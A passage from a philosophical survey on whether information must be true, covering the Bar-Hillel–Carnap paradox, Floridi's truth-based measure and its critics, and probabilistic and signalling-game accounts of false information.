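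But inf also behaves oddly, because two statements can carry more information together than the sum of their separate amounts. Suppose a thing has one of 64 combinations of properties. One statement narrows these to 32, another narrows them to a different 32, and only one combination is on both lists. Each statement carries one bit, but together they carry six because they identify the exact combination. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that there are at least two notions of amount of information, each with its own measure. A contradiction has the highest score on both measures.

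### True and false statements score alike

Nothing in the table depends on which state is actual. Suppose the road is open and the café is closed. Then A is true and "not A" is false, but each has a cont of 1/2. "A and B" is false but has a cont of 3/4, more than the true statement A and the same as "A and not B", which describes the situation exactly. If the café then opens, "A and B" becomes true and its cont stays the same.

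Since cont is 1 − *p*, it is the probability, before any evidence, that the statement is false. Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, similarly describes it as a measure of the likelihood that the statement is not the case. People who say more are more likely to be wrong, and anyone who asserts a contradiction is certain to be wrong.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, writing that a contradiction "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true." They granted that the result might seem strange at first, but replied that semantic information in their sense is "not meant as implying truth" and that a false sentence that says a great deal is highly informative.

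Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory measures the information in a sentence, and they left for later work the question of what a receiver gets from it. As an informal guide, they suggested thinking of semantic information as what a sentence would carry for an "ideal" receiver, who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics. They compared this receiver to the ideal gas of physics. Such a receiver would learn nothing from "17 × 19 = 323", which helps explain why tautologies score zero. Carnap and Bar-Hillel agreed that, in another sense of "information", the equation might tell some people quite a lot.

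However, the guide fails for contradictions. Carnap and Bar-Hillel themselves say that no ideal receiver would accept a contradiction, so the maximum score can only describe the sentence itself, not how much an ideal receiver would gain from it.

### Information that does not inform

Floridi named the result the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox, admitting to "a little hyperbole" because the theory is consistent. In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, he points out that under the theory, "a triangle has four sides" would have more content than the truth that the earth has only one moon. He traces the problem to two requirements that are plausible on their own. Content should increase as probability decreases, and informativeness should increase with content. A contradiction has a probability of zero, so it should have the most content by the first requirement, but the least by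 the second because it doesn't inform anyone of anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have objected both to the lack of a truth requirement in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's notion of information and to their use of it to explain informativeness. A defender of a truth-neutral account can give up that explanation of informativeness and still hold that information need not be true. Lundgren does this by separating whether something is information from how informative it is, the same distinction he uses against the argument from semantic loss. On his view, "The road is open, and it is closed" is information, but how informative it is may well depend on truth. He adds that one could perhaps quantify informativeness with Floridi's own truth-based measure without agreeing that all information is true.

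This removes the paradox as an objection to truth-neutral accounts. It does not defend Carnap and Bar-Hillel's further claim that false and even contradictory sentences are informative. Lundgren deliberately leaves open what informativeness is, and the answer is not obvious. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The false statement that 201 people will come is more informative, on any natural understanding of the word, than the true statement that between 100 and 200 will. The cont measure ranks these two correctly, since an exact number rules out more than a range does. But if every number was equally probable to begin with, cont gives "900 people will come" the same score as "201 people will come", even though a caterer who believed the first would waste far more food. Informativeness seems to depend both on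 how specific a statement is and on how close it is to the truth, and cont measures only the first.

Floridi had anticipated a reply like Lundgren's, that the paradox comes from confusing the quantity a statement has before anyone knows the actual state with the quantity it has once the state is known. He answers that this doesn't explain what cont measures. Both quantities are supposed to show how rich in information a statement is, and he sees "no uncontroversial sense" in which a contradiction or a lie could be richer than a truth. He suggests that cont measures the quantity of uninterpreted data in a message, and that it applies only to messages with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

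The suggestion that cont measures uninterpreted data is hard to accept. "A and B" and "A or B" are equally long strings of symbols, but cont scores the first three times as high as the second. That difference comes entirely from what "and" and "or" mean.

A defender of cont can answer more simply that it measures the strength of a claim, meaning how much a speaker commits herself to by making it. A contradiction commits her to everything, so it should have the maximum score. If cont measures strength, though, a high score doesn't count in a claim's favor, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel's phrase "highly informative" was a misleading description of it. The caterer's case also counts against Floridi's remark about lies, because the caterer would have been better off with "201" than with the vague truth even if whoever said it was lying.

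### Logic and belief

In *Information and Veridicality*, Fresco and Michael defend the classical result differently. They argue that it seems paradoxical only to someone who wrongly assumes that "information" and "informativeness" are synonyms, that logic is a theory of inference, or that an inference is rational whenever it is valid.

A contradiction has maximum content in the classical theory because classical logic allows every statement to be derived from it. Suppose someone accepts both that the road is open and that it is not. From "the road is open" it follows that either the road is open or the café serves whale. But the road is not open, so the café serves whale. Each step is valid, yet nobody who noticed the contradiction would start to believe that the café serves whale. They would instead give up one or both of their beliefs about the road. A contradiction can therefore imply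 every statement without giving anyone a reason to believe any of them.

This diagnosis also applies when no sentence contradicts itself. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define the information that a statement *j* adds to existing knowledge *i* as inf(*i* and *j*) − inf(*i*). If a driver is certain that the road is open and someone tells her that it is closed, the formula makes the added information infinite. (By cont it is 1/2, the difference between the maximum and the content of her existing knowledge.) "The road is closed" is an ordinary sentence, and it may be true. The problem is that the formula describes a receiver who adds each new statement to everything she already believed, whereas a sensible driver would reconsider her earlier belief.

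### Excluding impossible messages

The simplest reply is to exclude contradictions from the measure. Floridi reports that the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey ruled out inconsistent cases in advance as impossible outcomes, and that other writers gave them a value of zero. Shannon's theory never had the problem because it distributes probability only among messages that can occur.

Giving contradictions a score of zero is the less attractive choice. "A and not A" implies A, so by Carnap and Bar-Hillel's requirement it should contain at least as much information as A, but it would score 0 and A would score 1/2. Adding one clause that conflicts with the rest of a complete description of the three people in the census would also reduce its cont from 63/64, with equal weights, to 0.

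If the measure gives contradictions no score, the requirement still holds for every consistent statement. This exclusion could be criticized as a stipulation, but Ferguson, in *Two paradoxes of semantic information*, makes the same criticism of Dretske's and Floridi's theories, which exclude inconsistent statements "by fiat". The stipulation also doesn't cover the driver who was certain that the road was open, because the message she hears is consistent. To cover her case, the measure would have to exclude every message that conflicts with what the receiver already accepts, including messages that correct the receiver's mistakes.

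### Changing the logic

Some philosophers question the classical logic behind the result. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every other statement. *The Dissolution of Bar-Hillel–Carnap Paradox by Semantic Information Theory* (Gorsky, 2018) uses a paraconsistent logic in which a statement can be true, false or both. Two atomic sentences then give nine possible states instead of four. A contradiction holds in some of these states, so its probability is no longer zero and its inf is no longer infinite, and Gorsky concludes that the paradox vanishes.

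The contradiction's score is no longer infinite, but the ranking hardly improves. Suppose that the nine states are equally probable, and that a statement holds when it is either just true or both true and false. "A and not A" then holds in three states, which gives it a cont of 2/3 and an inf of 1.58. "A and B" holds in four, which gives it a cont of 5/9 and an inf of 1.17. A contradiction about the road would still score higher than a consistent report on both the road and the café. People found the classical result strange because it ranked contradictions above useful statements, and finite scores can produce the same ranking.

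Gorsky makes a better point about the value of contradictory messages, using a guessing game that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed in 1976. One player tries to find a number by asking yes-or-no questions, and the other player may lie. If the rules allow a single lie and the second player gives contradictory answers to the same question, she has used up her lie, and the questioner can trust all her other answers. But he has learned something about her, which has little to do with the number of states that her two answers rule out.

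Allo (2010), in *A classical prejudice?*, instead uses non-classical ideas against Floridi. Dialetheists believe that a few contradictions are true, such as the claim that the liar sentence is both true and false. Allo argues that this view is compatible with the veridicality thesis, which requires information to be true. A true contradiction would meet that requirement, so to exclude it Floridi would also need to say that information cannot be false. The extra condition makes no difference if no contradiction is true, as most readers think, but the truth requirement excludes all contradictions only under that assumption about logic.

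### Ordinary falsehoods

Even if the paradox is a good reason to exclude contradictions, it is no reason to exclude ordinary false statements. In the example of the road and the café, statements can have 16 different contents, one for each set of states that a statement might rule out. One belongs to tautologies and one to contradictions. Of the other 14, seven belong to true statements and seven to false ones, whichever state is actual. Excluding contradictions removes none of these seven false contents and doesn't change their scores.

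The false statements score higher on average, with a mean cont of 4/7 against 3/7 for the true ones. Three of the four most specific statements are always false, because only one complete description can be right. The best way to score well on this measure is to make detailed claims, whether or not they are true.

That may be a good reason to want a different measure of informativeness, but it is separate from the paradox. The paradox supports at most a requirement that information be consistent, and "the road is open" is consistent even when a rockfall has closed the road. Floridi recognised that he needed another argument to exclude false but consistent statements, so he turned to the altered manuscript about Sextus Empiricus. He also proposed a measure based on how far a statement is from the actual situation. It is meant to give contradictions a score of zero, but Coghill argues that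 Floridi's formula does not do so.

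## Does a truth-based measure of information remove the paradox?

Floridi describes his alternative to the classical measure as a move from "likelihood" to "likeness", because a statement's score depends on how closely it matches the actual situation, not on how improbable it is.

### How the measure works

The actual situation is the benchmark. Each statement has a discrepancy, *d*, a number between −1 and +1 that represents its distance from that situation. Floridi sets five conditions:

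- A true statement that describes the situation completely and precisely has a discrepancy of 0.
- A tautology has a discrepancy of +1.
- A contradiction has a discrepancy of −1.
- Any other true statement falls between 0 and +1, and the vaguer it is, the closer it comes to +1.
- Any other false statement falls between −1 and 0, and the less accurate it is, the closer it comes to −1.

Two formulas supply the values in between. For a false description that consists of several parts joined by "and",

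*d* = −(number of false parts) / (number of parts).

For a true but imprecise statement,

*d* = (number of possible situations in which it holds) / (number of possible situations).

The statement's informativeness is then 1 − *d*². Squaring removes the minus sign, so vagueness and error both lower the score.

Floridi's worked example has three objects with two properties each, which makes 64 possible situations, as in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's census of three people. Suppose all three people are young women. A full description has six parts, such as "*a* is female" and "*c* is young". One that is wrong only about *c*'s sex has a discrepancy of −1/6 and an informativeness of 1 − 1/36, or about 0.97.

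Floridi produces less precise true statements by replacing the five "ands" in the correct description with "ors", one at a time. After one replacement, the statement holds in three situations. After all five, it is true if at least one of the three people is female or young. It would be false only if all three were old men, so it holds in 63 of the 64 situations, and its informativeness is 0.03.

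| Statement | Discrepancy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Full description, all six parts right | 0 | 1 |
| True, holds in 3 situations | 3/64 | 0.998 |
| True, holds in 15 situations | 15/64 | 0.95 |
| True, holds in 31 situations | 31/64 | 0.77 |
| True, holds in 63 situations | 63/64 | 0.03 |
| Tautology | 1 | 0 |
| Full description, one part wrong | −1/6 | 0.97 |
| Full description, three parts wrong | −3/6 | 0.75 |
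| Full description, five parts wrong | −5/6 | 0.31 |
| Full description, all six parts wrong | −1 | 0 |
| Contradiction | −1 | 0 |

The formula penalises small errors less than Floridi intended. He wanted the first error in a description to lower the value most and each later one to lower it less, which he thinks is how errors work in experiments and in judgements of someone's trustworthiness. But 1 − *d*² falls most slowly near the truth, so the first error lowers the value by 0.03 and the sixth by 0.31. The formula (1 − |*d*|)² would do what he describes, and would give the description with one error a value of only 0.69.

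### Near-misses and vague truths

According to the veridicality thesis, the statement that holds in 63 situations is information, and the description with one error is not. Yet the description scores about thirty times as high as the statement.

The ranking is sensible. In Floridi's example of a library with nine people in it, "there are ten people in the library" is false but close, while "there is someone in the library" is true but vague. He accepts that a slightly inaccurate falsehood may be "pragmatically preferable" to a very vague truth. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that lies are not richer in information than truths, since by his own formula a lie with one false detail is more informative than many truths.

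Floridi could answer that informativeness is not the same as quantity of information, which he defines separately. He takes the area under the curve 1 − *d*² between 0 and 1 as one unit. A true statement with discrepancy *d* loses the share of that area between 0 and *d*, so the truth that holds in 31 situations contains about a third of a unit. He works this out only for true statements and leaves the quantity of misinformation for later. He can therefore say that a near-miss is highly informative but contains no information.

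De Medeiros finds this distinction unstable. The formula gives positive scores to both true and false statements, so nothing in it marks a boundary between them. The veridicality thesis comes from outside the formula and overrides some of its results. This is coherent, just as a race organiser can time every runner but give medals only to those who paid the entry fee. But it means that the scores are not evidence for the thesis. As Lundgren suggests, a truth-neutral theorist could use the same formula unchanged.

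Cevolani (2011), in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information*, asks what Floridi's claim that information "encapsulates truth" could mean. It might mean that a statement is informative only if it is true, only if it is close to the whole truth, or only if it is partly true. Floridi's measure does not meet the first condition, because it counts some false statements as informative. We could easily construct a measure that does, by using cont for true statements and giving every false one zero. Contradictions would then score zero, but so would a false statement such as "there are ten people in the library", and Cevolani thinks this is at least as counterintuitive as the paradox.

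### Whether contradictions really score zero

Coghill argues that Floridi never removed the paradox. "The road is open, and it is not open" has two parts, exactly one of which is false whether or not the road is open. The error formula therefore gives a discrepancy of −1/2 and an informativeness of 0.75. Longer contradictions of this kind also include at least one true part and one false part, so none can have a discrepancy of −1.

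Suppose the mountain road and the café at the top are both open. The true statement "the road is open" holds in two of the four possible situations, so it scores 0.75, the same as the contradiction. In the census, adding "and *c* is male" to the correct description would produce a contradictory description with one error in seven parts. It would score 0.98, more than a consistent description with one error.

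Coghill also points out the opposite problem. "The road is closed, and the café is closed" is wrong in both parts, so its discrepancy is −1 and it scores 0. But it describes a possible situation, and Floridi's fifth condition in the list above requires the discrepancy of such a statement to be above −1.

Floridi offers the error formula only for falsehoods that could have been true. He separately sets the value for contradictions at zero, which both Cevolani and de Medeiros describe as a stipulation. Coghill gets 0.75 for a contradiction only by using the formula outside its intended range. This doesn't resolve the problem with the description that is wrong in every part, because that description is within the formula's range.

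It also makes the solution less impressive. Other writers had already removed the paradox by assigning contradictions a value of zero, and if Floridi does the same, the formulas contribute nothing to the result. His reason is that no possible situation supports a contradiction, so no falsehood could be further from the actual situation. But the error formula measures distance differently, by counting wrong parts, and by that count a contradiction is always partly right.

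The two halves of the scale do not match either. Coghill takes a six-part description with one error, which has a discrepancy of −0.17, and makes it true by replacing one "and" with "or". The discrepancy jumps to +0.05 without passing through zero. Negative values measure the share of the six parts that are wrong, while positive values measure the share of the 64 possible situations that fit the description. Floridi gives no reason to treat a sixth of one as equal to a sixth of the other.

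D'Alfonso (2011), in *On Quantifying Semantic Information*, shows that a true statement can score no higher than a half-wrong one. Suppose four statements, A, B, C and D, are all true. "A and B, or B and C, or C and D" is then true, and it holds in eight of the sixteen possible situations. "A and B, but not C and not D" is half wrong. Both score 0.75, although D'Alfonso thinks the true one is more informative.

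Many false statements get no score. "The road and the café are not both open" is false if both are open, but it isn't a list of parts, so there are no errors to count. D'Alfonso calculates that Floridi's classes cover 14 types of statement, while the model with 64 situations can express 2⁶⁴ different propositions.

### A measure on which a statement and its negation tie

Coghill proposes a replacement that covers every statement and puts truth and falsity on two perpendicular axes instead of at opposite ends of a line. The score depends on how many of the *m* possible situations give the statement the same truth value as it has in the actual one. If there are *j* of these, the deviation is (*j* − 1)/(*m* − 1), and informativeness is one minus the square of the deviation.

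A contradiction is false in every situation, so *j* equals *m*, the deviation is 1 and the score is 0. The same holds for a tautology, which is true in every situation. This measure removes the paradox without a stipulation about contradictions.

The drawback is that a statement and its negation always receive the same score. If the road and the café are both open, "both are open" is the whole truth and scores 1. "They are not both open" also scores 1, although it is false. Coghill divides each statement into informativeness, misinformation and lack of information, which add up to 1, so on this measure the false statement contains no misinformation.

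Coghill acknowledges that the result is surprising and defends it with a familiar puzzle. One of two doors leads to a million dollars and the other to death. One of two guards always lies and the other always tells the truth. If you know which guard is which, you can ask either of them which door to take and, if you asked the liar, choose the other door. If you don't know, you can ask either guard which door the other would recommend, and take the opposite one. In both cases you learn as much from the liar as from the honest guard.

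The puzzle is solvable because the visitor knows the guards' habits and can correct for them. The driver who asks about the mountain road has no such knowledge, so if she hears "they are not both open", she will believe it and be wrong. Coghill's score seems to measure how much she would learn from finding out reliably *whether* the statement was true. That amount is the same for a statement and its negation, and it would be useful to someone choosing which question to ask. But it is a poor measure of how well an answer informs the person who receives it, and an odd one for a theory that requires information to be true.

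### Grading closeness to the truth

Philosophers of science had been working on a similar problem for decades. In 1963 Karl Popper introduced truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, so that he could say science progressed from one false theory to another closer to the truth. As Cevolani recounts, Popper counted a theory as closer if it had more true consequences and fewer false ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller each proved that, on this definition, a false theory could never be closer to the truth than any other theory. Many later definitions instead compare possible situations with the actual one, fact by fact.

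Frické (1997), in *Information using likeness measures*, suggested measuring information this way seven years before Floridi's paper. A theory's information would depend on its distance from the perfect theory, or from the right answer to the question that prompted it. The measure needed no probabilities, and Frické explicitly allowed false theories to contain information.

D'Alfonso works through a version that Tichý and the philosopher Graham Oddie developed. It scores a statement by taking every situation the statement leaves open, finding the proportion of basic facts on which each agrees with the actual situation, and averaging the results. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, the statement "it is hot and rainy" leaves two situations open, one that agrees on all three facts and one that agrees on two, so it scores 0.83. "It is hot, rainy and not windy" is false but scores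 0.67, the same as the true statement "it is hot".

This measure can score any consistent statement, true or false, but it has faults of its own. A tautology scores 0.5, because the possible situations taken together are right about half the facts. D'Alfonso compares the score to the expected value of a blind choice among the situations left open, which makes the 0.5 understandable, but he suggests setting tautologies to zero. A more specific truth can also score lower than a less specific one. With three basic facts, there are 2,187 ways to choose two true statements of which the first implies the second, and in 366 of them the first has the lower score. D'Alfonso devised another measure that avoids this second fault, although it still gives tautologies 0.5.

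A contradiction leaves no situations open, so there is nothing to average. D'Alfonso could have set its score to zero but thinks this would be too rash, because a database of a hundred truths still contains plenty of information after someone adds one conflicting entry. He therefore allows situations in which a statement is both true and false, and counts such a statement as half right. "It is hot and not hot, rainy and windy" then scores 0.67, while "it is hot and not hot, not rainy and not windy" scores 0.33. Like Gorsky's measure, this one uses a paraconsistent logic, but it doesn't rank a bare contradiction about the road above a correct report on the road and the café. It also seems closer to how people treat inconsistent records than a score of zero would be.

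Cevolani prefers a measure of partial truth, which scores a statement by the worst situation it leaves open instead of the average. The score is the proportion of basic facts on which that situation matches the actual world. A tautology scores zero without a special rule, because it leaves open the situation that differs from the actual world on every basic fact, but a contradiction still needs a special rule. In *Strongly Semantic Information as Information About the Truth*, Cevolani (2014) again concludes that partial truth is the most adequate way to make Floridi's idea precise.

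The table below applies the four measures to the case where the road and the café are both open. D'Alfonso's column uses the averaging method, with his extension for contradictions.

| Statement | True? | Floridi | Coghill | D'Alfonso | Cevolani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are open | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The road is open | Yes | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| At least one is open | Yes | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
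| The road is open and the café is closed | No | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are closed | No | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| They are not both open | No | No score | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The road is open or it is not | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The road is open and it is not | No | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The contradiction scores below the whole truth in every column, so all four measures avoid the classical result. They still allow ordinary falsehoods to carry information, since each measure gives at least one of them a positive score.

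The columns have little else in common. Under partial truth, for example, adding a false clause never lowers a statement's score, which is odd and matters for advice. If the café is in fact open, "the road is open and the café is closed" still scores as well as "the road is open", because the measure counts only the truth that a statement guarantees and ignores any falsehood. No measure has yet satisfied everyone. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (Cevolani and Festa, 2020) lists several requirements that a measure of truthlikeness might meet and reports that all but one are violated by at least one current approach.

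### Choosing the benchmark and the basic facts

Floridi's error formula does not separate a near miss from a large error in his own library example. If there are really nine people in the library, "there are ten people" is closer to the truth than "there are fifty people". But each is a single false statement, so the formula gives both a discrepancy of −1 and a score of 0. Floridi says that other applications may need their own ways of grading discrepancy. One could break the number down into basic facts, such as "there is at least one person" and "there are at least two". "Ten" would then be wrong about one of these facts and "fifty" about 41.

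But the scores depend on which facts count as basic. De Medeiros mentions an objection from the 1970s that a change of language can alter how close a theory appears to be to the truth. Suppose the road and the café are both open. One person says that only the café is open, and another says that both are closed. If the basic facts are whether the road is open and whether the café is open, the first person makes one mistake and the second makes two. If the basic facts are instead whether the road is open and whether the café's status is the same as the road's, the first person is wrong about both and the second is wrong only about the road. By Floridi's formula, this change lowers the first person's score from 0.75 to 0 and raises the second's from 0 to 0.75.

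Both vocabularies can describe every possible situation, so logic gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A driver may have a practical reason, because she cares more about the road than the café. D'Alfonso allows for this by giving some facts more weight than others.

De Medeiros has a related objection about the benchmark itself. Scoring "The present King of France is bald" requires knowing which situation it describes, but France has no king. The benchmark might be the fact that France is a republic, though the sentence doesn't seem to be about that. He raises the same worry about "the average European household consumes 4,200 kWh of electricity per year", since no particular household is the average one. This example is less troubling, because a statistician could divide total consumption by the number of households and compare the result with 4,200. A sentence about the temperature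 just after the Big Bang is harder, because physicists disagree about whether there was any such moment, and someone would have to settle that question before choosing a benchmark.

De Medeiros also objects that Floridi's definition of information presupposes what it is supposed to explain. The definition requires data to be well-formed, but data can be well-formed only relative to a code or a set of rules, which de Medeiros regards as already informational. His example is the Voynich manuscript, an illustrated book in an undeciphered script. Its symbols form patterns like those of a language, but without the rules nobody can establish whether they are well-formed. One could reply that the rules of a script are a practice its users follow, not a further piece of true, meaningful data. In any case, the objection does not count against the truth condition in particular. De Medeiros suggests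 that truth-neutral accounts avoid the circularity, but those that define information as well-formed, meaningful data keep the condition that creates it.

De Medeiros proposes replacing the strict truth requirement with a grade from 0 to 1 for how adequate a statement is in the context in which someone uses it. A grade of 1 would roughly correspond to what Floridi calls information. For the caterer who expects exactly 200 guests, "201 people will come" would be almost fully adequate. For an organiser whose hall has a legal limit of 200, it would be much less adequate, because she might turn someone away. De Medeiros presents the idea as a direction for research and has not yet given a formula for adequacy or explained how it would relate to discrepancy.

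## How can a false answer carry information?

A measure can give a false statement a positive score without explaining how the statement informs anyone. Truth-neutral accounts offer two explanations. When an adviser wrongly says that a road is "open", her answer may carry information because her answers usually match the state of the road, or because the word represents the road as open whether or not it is.

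### Raising a probability

The first explanation is Scarantino and Piccinini's account of natural information, on which a signal carries information about an event if it makes the event more probable:

P(event | signal) > P(event | no signal).

A ringing doorbell makes it more probable that a visitor is at the door. Occasional pranks don't remove this correlation, so even when a child rings and runs away, the ring carries information about a visitor. A signal carries more information the more it raises the probability.

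According to Scarantino and Piccinini, the child's ring carries the information that a visitor is *probably* at the door. It doesn't carry the information that a visitor is at the door, which would require a visitor. They think that people never learn more from an ordinary doorbell than that a visitor is probably there, and that this is enough to make them answer the door.

In *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, Stegmann concludes that the child's ring carries true information about something that didn't happen, rather than false information, because the information that a visitor is probably at the door is true even if nobody is there. The account is therefore closer to Dretske's than it first appears, since he also allowed that information *about* something comes in degrees.

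The two sides still disagree about which notion of information matters. Scarantino and Piccinini argue that the notion that comes in degrees is the one that matters for explaining behaviour, because animals rely on imperfect correlations. An animal that runs from the sound of a predator, for example, will sometimes run from something harmless that makes the same sound.

Experiments on learning support them. Stegmann describes how the psychologist Robert Rescorla played tones to rats and gave them electric shocks. When the probability of a shock was 0.4 with the tone and zero without it, the rats came to associate the two as strongly as they could. A probability of 0.2 with the tone was nearly as effective. But when the probability was 0.2 both with and without the tone, the rats hardly learned the association. The tone had to make a shock more likely for the rats to learn from it, even if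 it didn't guarantee one.

### What the receiver already knows

Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* later added background data to the account. A signal carries information about a state of affairs, relative to some background data, if it changes the probability of that state given those data. Suppose a neighbour across the street sees the child ring the bell and run off. The ring makes a visitor more probable relative to what the people indoors know, but not relative to what the neighbour knows.

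Dretske's *k* played a similar role, but he also required the signal to raise the probability to 1. Scarantino thinks this requirement conflates two kinds of support. Incremental support is how much the signal changes the probability, and overall support is how high the probability is afterwards. A symptom that raises the probability of a disease from 1% to 2% provides incremental support, but the patient almost certainly doesn't have the disease. A full description of a signal's content would list both figures for every state the signal bears on.

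Scarantino defends the account against the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a signal is a natural sign of an event only if the event occurs. Suppose a rat has learned to expect a shock when a bell rings, but once in a thousand trials the bell is followed by sugar pellets instead. On that occasion, by Millikan's standard, the bell is a sign of sugar. The rat still freezes, because the bell is strong evidence of a shock even though none is coming. The driver who sets off for a closed road is in a similar position.

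This is a good argument that correlation explains behaviour in cases of error, but it is less clear that it shows anything about the individual ring. Stegmann points out that the past correlation explains why the rat is disposed to freeze, and the disposition explains why it freezes now. This explanation works even if only bells in general, and not this particular ring, carry information about shocks.

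The account also has drawbacks, which Scarantino accepts. Because a belief produced by this kind of information may be false, the account cannot define knowledge as belief produced by information. Information also does not exist independently of possible receivers, because how much a signal carries depends on the background data. Once the data are fixed, though, the amount is objective, much as a car's speed is objective relative to an observer.

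### Representations that can be false

Natural information of this kind is never false. Scarantino and Piccinini hold that false information is nonnatural information, which they identify with representation. Anything that can represent the world can also misrepresent it. A false answer of "open" still represents the road as open, so it carries information in this nonnatural sense.

Scarantino and Piccinini call false content information mainly because scientists do. Psychologists routinely describe people as processing false information. One study the pair cite, by Yiwei Chen, found that older adults were more likely than young adults to believe false information. Computer scientists also count any meaningful data that a computer handles as information, and a program that sorts a list of addresses works the same way whether or not the addresses are correct. If information had to be true,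 these scientists would be mistaken about their own subjects, because minds and computers would process misinformation as well as information. Scarantino and Piccinini call this view "uncharitable, awkward, and unnecessary."

They also argue from computer instructions. The same string of digits can serve as either data or an instruction. Instructions carry information even though they are neither true nor false, so it is hard to see why false data should not carry information too. This argument is weaker, because Floridi restricts his thesis to factual content and accepts that instructions are information in another sense.

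The philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson had already objected to appeals of this sort. He argued that "information" has so many uses that no theory could capture them all, so a theory can't be faulted for leaving some out. Scarantino and Piccinini accept the premise, but reply that a truth requirement excludes the uses most important to explanations in cognitive science and computer science, not just a few odd ones. They do not object to a concept of true information for a theory of knowledge, but they reject Floridi's claim that every theory of information must require truth.

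That seems right, but scientific usage supports one half of their account more than the other. According to Stegmann, researchers who study animals often use "information" for something other than a rise in probability. For example, a rat that falls ill after eating a new food will avoid that food afterwards. Researchers describe such learning in terms of information, even though the food and the illness have coincided only once.

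Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for eagles, which raises the probability that an eagle is coming. It also raises the probability that a two-eyed object is coming, and that other monkeys are running into the bushes. Researchers give only the eagle as the call's content, because they equate the content with what the call makes other monkeys think of. Similarly, an adviser's "open" raises the probability that the café at the top of the road will have customers, but the word doesn't mean that. So how scientists use the word "information" is fairly good evidence that information can be false, but rather poor evidence that it consists in raising probabilities.

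### Skyrms's measure

In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) hopes to derive meaning from probabilities. He studies signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both players' payoffs depend on whether the act suits the state. Lewis assumed rational players, but Skyrms lets their strategies arise through evolution or trial and error, so the players can be bacteria as well as people.

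The information that a signal carries in favour of a state is

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)].

Suppose 25% of the snakes in a region are venomous, but 80% of those with bright bands are. The information that bright bands carry in favour of "venomous" is log₂ (0.80 / 0.25), or 1.68 bits. The figure for "harmless" is log₂ (0.20 / 0.75), or −1.91 bits, which is negative because the bands make the snake less likely to be harmless.

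The calculation doesn't depend on whether the particular snake the observer sees is venomous. One banded snake in five is harmless, but its bands carry the same 1.68 bits in favour of "venomous" as the bands of a venomous snake.

Skyrms calls the list of these figures for all possible states the signal's informational content. Their average, weighted by each state's probability after the signal, is the quantity of information in the signal. For the bands it is 0.8 × 1.68 − 0.2 × 1.91, or 0.96 bits. Skyrms built this account from existing ideas. Martínez notes in *Deception as Cooperation* that the figure for a single state is sometimes called pointwise mutual information, and that programs for analysing text use it widely. Isaac (2018) traces this notion of content to Alan Turing's secret work at Bletchley Park.

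Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that a receiver wants to know how the world probably is, not how the probabilities have changed. A walker who sees bright bands needs to know that the snake is probably venomous. Once she knows that, learning that the probability used to be lower doesn't help her. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the signal's content could instead be the probabilities after the signal, here 0.8 and 0.2.

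This alternative lets us measure how accurate a signal is on a particular occasion. A signal's distance from the truth is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the actual state. If the banded snake is venomous, the distance is 0.32 bits, and if it is harmless, the distance is 2.32 bits. A walker who didn't notice the bands on a harmless snake would be only 0.42 bits from the truth, so seeing them takes her 1.91 bits further away. Skyrms's formula gives the same figure for "harmless", with the sign reversed. Accuracy is therefore separate from the signal's content, which is the same for both snakes.

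### Why correlation alone does not allow falsehood

The main objection to such theories is that correlation doesn't determine what a false signal means. Vervets sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. We would naturally say that the call then falsely means there is a leopard nearby. But the call correlates with cheetahs as well as leopards, so based on correlation it could equally mean "leopard or cheetah", which is true.

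In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch shows that Skyrms's theory rules out false content. In the theory, a signal's propositional content depends on which states the signal excludes, meaning those whose probability it reduces to zero. If a signal excludes every state but two, it means that one of those two obtains. Since the theory treats probabilities as frequencies, the sender never uses a signal in a state that the signal excludes. But the signal would be false only if the sender used it in such a state, so it can never be false.

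The adviser on the mountain road shows how serious this is. She is right nine times in ten, so her "open" rules out neither possibility and means only that the road is open or closed, which cannot be false. If she were always right, "open" would mean that the road is open, but she would never say it when the road was closed.

An easy repair would be to let a signal exclude any state it makes sufficiently improbable. Birch rejects this for Dretske's reasons, since information would no longer be preserved under conjunction and copying. Readers who side with Suppes will not mind that. But the repair would also make a word's meaning depend on the accuracy of the person using it. With a cut-off of 10%, "open" would mean that the road is open when an adviser with a 9% error rate said it, but not when one with an 11% error rate did.

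Another popular fix appeals to biological function. On this view, the leopard call has the function of indicating leopards, and a call is false when it fails to do so, just as a heart is defective when it fails to pump. Birch points out that this doesn't fit deception, because an animal that gives a false signal to get something from a rival may be functioning perfectly well.

### Two ways to allow false content

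Birch's own answer is that a signal means what it would indicate under ideal conditions. The ideal is a "separating equilibrium", a stable pattern in which senders use a different signal for each state, so each signal identifies exactly one state. Real populations often fall short of this, so Birch defines a signal's content as what it would indicate at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behaviour.

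Birch illustrates the idea with John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game. An animal that is either healthy or needy can ask a relative for water, at a small loss to itself, and the water benefits it more if it is needy. Suppose that some healthy animals ask too, but that only needy ones would ask at the nearest separating equilibrium. Then asking means "I am needy", and a healthy animal that asks is sending a false signal.

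The weak point is the word "nearest", which could mean the equilibrium that requires the fewest animals to change their behaviour or the one that the population would reach soonest. Birch accepts that these can differ, and that a signal may then have no definite content.

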